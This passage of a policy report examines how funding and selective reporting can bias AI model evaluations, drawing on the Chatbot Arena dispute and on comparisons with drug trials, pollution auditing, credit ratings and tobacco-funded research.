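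This is more than many evaluators disclose, and it would have prevented the surprise of 2024. But Epoch AI gives amounts for nearly all its grants and for none of its company work, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can therefore see that Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025, but not what OpenAI paid for the benchmark itself or how much Epoch AI would lose if one of its named customers left.

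### Publishing the best of several scores

A company can also raise its published score on a test it has never seen by having an evaluator test several variants of a model and publishing only the highest score. Even if ten variants are equally good, their scores will differ because every test involves some luck, so the highest score belongs to the luckiest variant.

If a company tests ten equally capable variants of a model and their scores follow a bell curve, the best score will overstate their true level by about 1.54 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, ten variants with a true score of 1,200 will produce a top score of about 1,215. Testing more variants raises the top score further, but each one adds less than the one before.

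| Variants tested | Expected gain from publishing the best | Gain if *s* is 5 points | Gain if *s* is 11 points | Gain if *s* is 27 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 8 | 17 | 42 |
| 27 | 2.00*s* | 10 | 22 | 54 |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 11 | 25 | 61 |

Dave and colleagues use a common shortcut, *s*√(2 ln *N*) for *N* variants, which is too high when *N* is small. It gives 2.15*s* for ten variants.

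In practice, variants differ in quality, so the winner usually owes its place partly to merit, but the published score doesn't show how much. A company that tests one model can post the same score as a company that tests twenty and publishes the best result, but the second company's score probably owes more to chance.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best evidence on selective reporting comes from Arena's ranking of AI models, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns these "battles" into a score for each AI model, with more credit for beating strong opponents. On the usual scale, a model with a 50-point lead over another beats it about 57% of the time.

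*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants under aliases and had no obligation to publish the results. To count the variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from January to March 2025 and recorded how the unnamed models answered questions about their identity. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found no private variants from academic groups.

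Meta made one model public after 27 private tests, and the model entered the leaderboard in second place. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports this without naming the company.

Private testing also gave companies data. Each battle sends a real user's question to the developer's servers, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena also effectively withdrew 205 models from battles without telling their makers, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

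To test how much Arena data improves a model's results, the researchers trained a small model on different data mixtures. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from the platform. The version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Results on other tasks improved little, so the training had mostly taught the model to please Arena's users.

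The study has a conflict of interest of its own. Most of its authors worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and they began the research after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than rivals' models. They disclose this in the paper. The other authors came from universities and a nonprofit laboratory, and much of the data is public.

### How large was the effect?

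Arena disputed most of these findings. It said that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also put the share of battles for open models at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. These two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that have downloadable weights but are otherwise less open, which together make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

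The dispute over selective reporting is harder to settle because it depends on the size of *s*, the spread in scores among variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. These gains imply *s* values of about 65 and 27, so they can't both describe the same simulation. Arena fairly objected that the researchers had picked *s* arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which implies an *s* of about 5.

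The result of an experiment on the live platform falls between the two. The Cohere team submitted two identical copies of a model without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The margins of error suggest an *s* of about 11, which would put the best of ten scores about 17 points above the average. Arena replied that the margins overlapped, so the two scores didn't differ meaningfully. This is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the higher score benefits even if the difference is meaningless.

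The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model that did differ, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of the 38-point gap may be luck, since their margins of error also overlap slightly. Arena considers it good if its tests help developers find their best model. That is reasonable when the versions really differ, although "best" here means best liked by Arena's voters.

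Meta, for example, entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena that it had customised to appeal to human voters and that differed from the version the public could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena also added the downloadable version to the platform. Its April 2026 policy requires a developer that wants an early score to confirm in writing that it will release the same model Arena tested.

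Arena's strongest argument is that new votes reduce the error caused by luck. Suppose selection has made a model's score 12 points too high after 2,000 votes. If all votes count equally, another 2,000 votes cut the error to about 6 points, and 10,000 new votes cut it to about 2. But journalists and customers are most attentive in the first days after a launch, when the error is largest.

After the paper came out, Arena began to label some new scores "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. Under the policy it published in May 2025, the label applied only when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, so a company that tested exactly ten could gain 1.54*s* and get no label. Arena also agreed to list retired models and to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

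Arena did not adopt the two changes that would have dealt with selection most directly: publishing every variant's score and capping the number of variants, perhaps at three at a time. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and quietly drop the weaker ones. He also thought the public could learn from the hidden scores how reliably each company builds good models. A milder option would be for Arena to publish the number of variants tested beside each score, which would let readers adjust for luck without revealing secrets about unreleased models.

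### Hoping to sell something else

LMArena was a university project when most of this testing took place. When it announced it would become a company, it hadn't fully worked out a business model, but it expected AI developers to want neutral evaluations and promised never to favour any of them. Investors put in $100 million in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and LMArena launched its paid evaluation service that September.

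In January 2026, Arena raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). Its annualized revenue grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June. In October, it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion from investors including the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports.

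OpenAI, Google and xAI use Arena's evaluations to refine their models, according to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*, and all three appear on its public leaderboard. Arena's chief executive acknowledges that customers pay for what they use and that the revenue isn't recurring (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). An unhappy developer could therefore spend less next month without cancelling anything or explaining why.

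Arena has promised to judge every public model by the same method, regardless of its commercial interests. Its design gives some protection because voters don't know which models they are comparing, so staff can't easily steer the votes. But staff decide how often each model appears, which models retire and how many private variants a developer may test. Singh and colleagues criticised these decisions before Arena had any revenue from evaluations, and the decisions now affect its paying customers. No evidence has emerged that Arena has changed a ranking to please a customer.

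Other evaluators sell products that have little to do with testing. Scale AI, which labels data for companies that train AI models, also publishes rankings of models. In September 2025, it launched a leaderboard based on votes from contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Such a company has a reason to keep developers happy, because their data contracts may be worth far more to it than a leaderboard.

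An evaluator that sells training data could also favour its customers without meaning to. If the same specialists write a customer's training data and the evaluator's secret test questions, models trained on that data may do better on the test because they have learned those specialists' style and idea of a good answer. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats both Scale and Chatbot Arena as private evaluators, meaning they hide some or all of the process by which they reach a score.

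Dave and colleagues simulated what happens when an evaluator starts charging developers. AI companies could pay for extra submissions, publish the best result and learn early what scored well on new benchmarks. In two runs in which language models made the companies' decisions, the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction widened slightly. Market concentration fell in those runs but rose on average in 30 runs in which the companies followed fixed rules. Two runs are too few to be conclusive, but the difference suggests that the wider effects of charging depend heavily on how companies respond.

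### Held-out items

Evaluators usually guard against companies knowing the test by keeping some benchmark tasks secret, so that developers can't train on them or tune their models to them. The evaluator can then compare a model's scores on these *held-out items* with its scores on the public ones. If a model gets 80% on the public items and 65% on equally difficult held-out ones, much of the difference probably comes from familiarity with the public items.

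Secrecy is hard to maintain, though. An outsider who tests a closed model normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, as happens in every Arena battle. The questions are less secret after the first test unless the developer agrees not to keep them or secure hardware prevents it from reading them. Held-out questions also don't stop selective reporting. A company that can submit ten variants to a secret test and publish only the best score still gains 1.54*s*, so the evaluator also has to limit submissions or publish every score. And because outsiders can't inspect secret questions for mistakes or bias, they have to trust the evaluator more.

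Dave and colleagues explored a possible further problem in an October 2026 simulation of six AI companies, an evaluator, funders, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of consumers over 40 simulated months. Language models played the companies, funders and regulator, while fixed rules governed consumers. Each AI system had a level of ability in each of six areas, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. Each benchmark weighted those areas differently, and each group of consumers had its own needs.

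The researchers then compared a world where all 13 benchmarks were public with one where all were private. They measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs best matched the benchmark. In the ten pairs of runs with language models, private items narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In 50 pairs of runs with fixed rules, private items narrowed the gap on nine benchmarks and widened it on four.

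The gap widened because the private items didn't reward quite the same abilities as the public ones. The change in a model's score is roughly

change in score = Σ ability × (private weight − public weight)

where the sum covers the six areas. Suppose a medical benchmark gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35, and a model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning. Its public score is 0.57. If the private items happen to need more reasoning, with weights of 0.45 and 0.55, its score rises to 0.61. The model knows no more medicine than before, and doctors are no happier with it, but the secret test makes it look better.

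In the simulation, this happened to clinical reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded reasoning more than knowledge, so companies had invested more in reasoning. When the researchers kept the items private but gave them the same weights as the public ones, the pattern disappeared. Each benchmark's gap then widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly as expected by chance.

As Dave and colleagues stress, a simulation like this generates hypotheses and doesn't confirm them. They chose the weights and defined satisfaction by formula, and some of the results depend on those choices. Against consumers who care mainly about safety, for example, four of the 13 benchmarks switch between narrowing and widening. The model also combines memorised questions and differences in content into a single number, although they need different fixes. An evaluator could replace memorised questions but would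 have to rebalance the test to fix differences in content.

Evaluators could test the hypothesis on real benchmarks by giving both the public and the secret items to many models and checking whether the models rank in roughly the same order on each. If models known for strong reasoning but weaker medical knowledge consistently rank higher on the secret half of a medical benchmark than on the public half, the secret half is probably measuring something other than medicine.

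## What other fields show about judgement paid for by interested parties

Most of the evidence on AI evaluators is about who pays them, and very little of it tests whether the payment changed a finding. Medicine, pollution control and finance have relied on paid judgement for much longer. Researchers in those fields have compared similar judgements paid for by different parties, and in one case they tested the effect of changing the payment rules.

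### Drug trials

Companies that make drugs and medical devices pay for much of the research on them. Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, has reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reports its results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that something happened 27% more often in industry-sponsored studies than in the others.

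| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | Very low |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | Not graded |
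| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | Not graded |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored ones would. The interval for harms is too wide to support any conclusion.

The review found little sign that the industry trials were careless or rigged, which would have been the simplest explanation. Standard quality checks cover whether researchers randomised patients properly, concealed the allocation beforehand, followed patients up and reported all planned outcomes. Industry studies did about as well as the others on all of these, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias that standard quality assessments can't explain.

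A well-run trial can still favour its sponsor if the sponsor compares its drug with a weak treatment or chooses an outcome on which the drug does best. Sponsors may also get favourable results innocently, by paying for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect to work, and a review that only compares trials by funder can't rule this out. But choosing promising drugs would not explain why conclusions matched results less often in industry studies, though that finding rests on only six papers.

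A sponsor's degree of control may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Openness about methods made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a publicly available full protocol and 84% of the rest, a gap that chance could explain.

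### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required independent audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Under the original system, each plant hired a certified audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of a firm that filed false reports.

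But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

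In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched these *back-checks*. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

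The team also ran back-checks at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors that it might. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had been deliberately polluting right up to the limit to save money, the back-check readings would have clustered there too.

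Under the old system, 29% of audit readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant as compliant. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still weren't completely truthful, since their readings bunched below the limit more than the back-checks did.

The new system seems to have changed how firms reported, rather than just attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when the firm was working under the new rules.

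Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system. Some of that gap came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduced the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

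The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

### What the experiment can't separate

Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as a single package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, payment from a central fund, the higher fixed fee, the back-checks or the accuracy bonus.

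Reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump in the old system. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for everyone in the new system at once, so some other change at the start of that year could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors in the old system reported more accurately after a recent back-check.

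The parts also seem to need one another. Without checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency is valuable even with checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old fee can't afford to take the measurements. The experiment is strong evidence for the whole package, but it doesn't show that moving the money into a central fund alone would have achieved much.

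The researchers estimated very roughly that the package cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They followed it for only two years and acknowledge that back-checkers and auditors might eventually have colluded.

### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They once charged the investors who used the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

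When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, because S&P might have been too pessimistic before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies paid by investors. An agency with more revenue or better access to a company's managers might do better work. The early switch is therefore stronger evidence that payment affected ratings than that it made them worse.

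More recent evidence is less favourable to the agencies. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. A downgrade from A to A- would have cost Disney up to $225,000 a year on one $2.25 billion credit line. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, an agency was 26% less likely to downgrade its client in a given quarter. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. Among companies with the same rating, those with more to lose from a downgrade were closer to default, which suggests their ratings were too generous.

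Moody's and S&P later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the pattern in these loans weakened after the settlements, which punished the agencies but left issuers paying for the ratings.

Banks, as expert readers of ratings, partly corrected for the bias by charging higher interest on loans where the agency had a stronger reason to avoid a downgrade. But they also sold those loans more often and more quickly, and the later buyers, such as mutual funds, demanded much less extra interest for the same risk.

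Having investors pay for ratings again would not remove every conflict of interest, because an investor that already owns a company's bonds may also prefer a high rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found preliminary evidence that clients' positions biased investor-paid ratings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

### A foundation funded by a tobacco company

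In September 2017, the cigarette maker Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for twelve years to a new nonprofit, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation's defence was that its governance protected it from the donor's influence. According to its World Economic Forum profile, its bylaws gave it an independent research agenda and barred the tobacco industry from influencing its spending or activities.

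The World Health Organization (WHO) refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. WHO (2017) acknowledged open questions about less harmful tobacco products but argued that tobacco companies should not fund the research. It pointed to the industry's history of misleading the public and to Philip Morris's continued opposition to policies such as graphic health warnings. Its objection was to the source of the money and didn't depend on finding fault with any particular study.

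The foundation's contract with its donor gave it less independence than the bylaws suggested. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023) report in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* that the 2018 agreement made the funding conditional on work on "tobacco harm reduction" rather than broader tobacco control. Harm reduction largely means moving smokers to products such as e-cigarettes, which Philip Morris sells. Even if the company never contacted a researcher, it had chosen a field in which useful findings could help its business.

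In 2020, the foundation and Philip Morris revised the agreement. They changed "free from influence" to "free from improper influence" and added a clause allowing the foundation to exchange information with the company. These changes weakened the promise on which the foundation's defence relied, though they don't prove that Philip Morris interfered.

Legg and colleagues also found that the foundation's research matched all seven types of "safe" research that industries have used to protect their products. This is weaker evidence than the contract, because they went looking for those types and didn't compare the foundation's research with similar work that had other funders.

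Philip Morris ended its agreement with the foundation in October 2023 with a final payment of $140 million. The foundation had received a total of $407 million from the company, according to TobaccoTactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*, a page by industry critics at the University of Bath. It renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024 and says it no longer accepts tobacco money, although its bylaws would still allow it to. Asian Trader's *Formerly Philip Morris backed foundation severs ties with nicotine industry* reports that its new chief executive, Cliff Douglas, said doubts about its independence could be "laid to rest". The head of the British charity ASH replied that the tobacco money had "irredeemably tainted" it.

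Douglas had a point, since a foundation that already has its money doesn't need to please the donor to get next year's payment. But this foundation still gets most of its income from investments it bought with Philip Morris's money, and WHO's *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024) repeated the advice not to work with it.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The medical evidence is most relevant to how evaluators design their tests. An evaluator can follow every standard rule and still make design choices that favour a funder, and a checklist of good practice might not reveal this. However, nobody can yet repeat Cochrane's analysis for AI, because AI evaluations vary widely and the contracts behind them are mostly confidential. Most published medical trials declare their funding, and many are similar enough to pool. A small start would be for company-funded and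 grant-funded evaluators to test the same model for the same risk, so that others could compare the results.

The Gujarat results also suggest that hiring people of good character isn't enough, because the same audit firms reported differently under different incentives. The same is probably true of AI evaluators that do both grant-funded and company-funded work.

Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified to do much the same job. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model, and they specialise. If three can run a particular biosecurity test and one already works for the developer, only two remain to choose between at random. Both may also hope for later contracts from that developer, so random assignment wouldn't fully remove the incentive to be lenient.

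Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to put a lot of work into learning a client's business. Longer assignments would therefore suit audits of AI companies' internal systems. The researchers also note that auditors may guard their reputations more carefully when they have few competitors, but they doubt that this is enough without oversight, and the record of the rating agencies is a good reason for that doubt.

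Back-checks have a more basic problem in AI evaluation, which often has no settled measure of a correct finding. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe with the same equipment. A second team of AI evaluators could also rerun a fixed benchmark on the same version of a model and expect about the same score. But no instrument measures whether a model would deceive its operators or give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. An evaluator paid for agreeing with a second team would have a reason to guess that team's conclusion, and if both missed the same danger, both would look accurate.

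AI companies can also refuse to give evaluators access. A plant in Gujarat that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, though roughly three in ten plants still filed nothing in each year of the experiment. Most AI companies face no comparable penalty for turning away an evaluator they didn't choose. A law can require an audit, as Illinois has done, but Gujarat's plants were already required to file audits when they were buying false reports. The law would also have to settle who picks and pays the auditor. A central AI assessment fund could take over the payment, but it would still need a way to assign evaluators, check their work and get them access.

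WHO's policy of avoiding the industry is even less practical for AI, because evaluators can't test an unreleased model without its developer's help, whereas tobacco researchers can buy cigarettes in a shop. AI companies also have no record comparable to that of the tobacco companies, which an American court found had conspired for decades to deceive the public. The foundation's contract is still a useful warning for AI evaluators whose donors choose to fund a subject in which they have a commercial interest.

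## Foundations and donors whose money comes from AI

Foundation grants are supposed to let evaluators work without money from the companies they test. This works only if the donor has no stake in those companies. Some of the largest donors to AI safety work were early investors in Anthropic, and some newer donors work there, so part of the money that replaces company funding comes from company shares.

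### How a grant can carry the donor's interest

Suppose a donor owns $5 billion of shares in an AI company and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. The evaluator finds a serious flaw in the company's new model, and the share price falls by 1%. The donor loses $50 million, ten times the grant. The donor may not mind, and may even have made the grant hoping someone would find such flaws. But the evaluator's director can also calculate the loss, and may start to worry about next year's grant even if nobody at the foundation mentions it.

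Once a donor moves the shares into a charity, the charity, rather than the donor, loses money when the price falls. If the charity holds the $5 billion and gives away 5% of its assets a year, the same 1% fall in price cuts its annual giving by $2.5 million, so its staff and the groups it supports have a mild interest in the company's success. Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments would nearly end that interest, though the donor might still have friends at the company and believe in its approach.

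### Early investors in Anthropic

Coefficient Giving's main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a non-voting observer on its board, according to a New York Times article quoted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

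Moskovitz's transfer of his Anthropic shares to a nonprofit is a good answer to the charge that he would get richer from a lenient evaluation. But outsiders can't tell from it whether the nonprofit still holds the shares or what it will spend the money on. AI evaluators have little reason to care about Anthropic's share price if the money goes to malaria nets, but more if it pays for AI evaluations. Naming the nonprofit would answer much of this.

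As Anthropic went public in November 2026, Moskovitz told the Times that AI was "moving too fast" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. This suggests that he isn't donating to get flattering test results.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other early investor who gives heavily to AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an account published on Substack, reports that he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and is an observer on its board. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given $150 million since 2019, and he is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates twelve AI companies on their safety practices. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its projects, including its rating method. Anthropic consistently ranks first, which may be deserved, but SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy that would help readers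 judge.

Foundations outside this circle have also bought Anthropic shares. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX put $500 million into Anthropic before collapsing, and its estate sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million, according to Fortune (2025). ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that the buyers included the Ford Foundation ($5 million), the Omidyar Network ($1.5 million) and the Nathan Cummings Foundation ($1 million).

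These holdings are tiny compared with Moskovitz's. But Ford and Omidyar both belong to Humanity AI, the $500 million coalition that might eventually pay for evaluations. An evaluator that refused money from anyone who had ever bought Anthropic shares would rule out both, and they are among the likelier alternatives to Coefficient Giving. Any workable rule needs a threshold, since even a foundation with an ordinary stock-market fund owns a little of Google and Microsoft.

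### From the foundation to the company

Holden Karnofsky founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, with Moskovitz and Tuna. He was its chief executive and later co-chief executive, and he served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He joined Anthropic in early 2025 after a period at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he wrote about companies' voluntary safety commitments. He works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. The policy is Anthropic's version of the approach to safeguards that METR prototyped.

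Karnofsky, a former head of the largest funder in the field, therefore helps to write rules that outsiders assess. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In an online comment, he wrote that he had expected readers to assume his wife owned significant Anthropic equity, and that he had edited a post to say so. He declined to disclose the amount. He also apologised for seeming to dismiss the conflict of interest, and said he hadn't meant to claim that it had no effect on his views.

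*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. It also says that "no mechanism exists" to rule this out, but offers no evidence for this strong claim about a foundation's internal rules. Karnofsky is more likely to have influenced the grants through his ideas. Grant officers who learned the field under him may share his view that voluntary company policies are worth building on, and may fund evaluators who agree. That could have happened even if he had left for a university, but his job and his wife's shares now give him a financial interest in the same view.

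### The founders' pledge and the OpenAI Foundation

Much larger sums may be on the way. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their stakes in the company to philanthropy. Anthropic repeated the pledge in its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimates the founders' combined holdings at about $99.3 billion and the pledged part at about $79.4 billion, based on the share counts and the latest private price. One-tenth of 1% of the pledged amount would be about $79 million, roughly four times what Open Philanthropy gave for evaluations and benchmarks in 2024.

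Evaluators can't count on any of the pledged money yet, because the pledges are voluntary and revocable and the founders haven't decided when to give or to whom. They could give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes.

The founders can also give away shares without losing their say in the company. Together they hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and a founder needs to keep only 2% of the ordinary (Class A) shares he or she held at the listing to help decide how to cast those votes. A founder could therefore give the other 98% to organizations that test the company and still help run it.

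The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to appoint most of Anthropic's board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders would therefore still be responsible for how well the company does, even after giving away most of their wealth. Moskovitz can be defended fairly well on the grounds that he no longer gains personally, but that defence is weaker for them.

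Anthropic also has a corporate Public Benefit Fund, separate from the founders' pledges, that could make grants to nonprofits. Sataua values the fund's shares at about $50 billion, at the same private price. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that charities were already preparing to expand. The prospect of grants gives the company's wealth some influence before anyone has received any money. An evaluator that hopes for a grant from a founder in 2028 has a reason to be tactful in 2026, and its accounts would not reveal that reason.

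Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. OpenAI's main one is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The evaluator Transluce classes the foundation as an AI developer because substantially the same people govern the foundation and the company.

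Moskovitz risks only money if he disagrees with Anthropic in public, whereas a director of the OpenAI Foundation has duties that include overseeing OpenAI. A grant from the foundation to an evaluator of OpenAI's models would be close to company sponsorship, even though the foundation is a charity. The same concern could apply to grants from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, depending on who ends up controlling it.

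### Checking the numbers

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* is useful because it brings many of these links together, but several of its figures don't survive a check.

| Claim in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* | Other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' pledge could reach $37.8 billion | Sataua calculates $79.4 billion from the October 2026 filing | Out of date |
| Coefficient Giving has given $336 million to all causes since 2011 | Its budget passed $1 billion in 2025 alone | Wrong |
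| The pledge is about seven times that $336 million | $37.8 billion is about 112 times $336 million | Wrong |
| Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 | Fortune reported the hire in February 2025 | Consistent |
| METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts | METR lists Pew among its supporters | Confirmed |

The $336 million probably refers to AI safety grants since 2017, because the account describes the same figure that way elsewhere. That would average about $37 million a year, which is plausible given that Open Philanthropy recorded $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024. The account also estimates that this was 30% to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding, but the percentage depends heavily on what counts as safety work.

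Its details about Tallinn and SaferAI may well be right, but given the other mistakes, anyone relying on them should first check them against SaferAI's accounts and Tallinn's statements.

### Accepting or refusing employees' gifts

Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems, accepts gifts from AI companies' employees and publishes the total. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees provided 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees 6%. These were all unrestricted gifts from the employees' personal holdings. The companies paid Transluce nothing, and as of November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

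Donors can't steer an unrestricted gift toward a flattering project or away from an awkward one. Transluce also refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. But donors can always stop giving, and if every Anthropic donor did so after a harsh report on Claude, Transluce would lose almost a third of its income.

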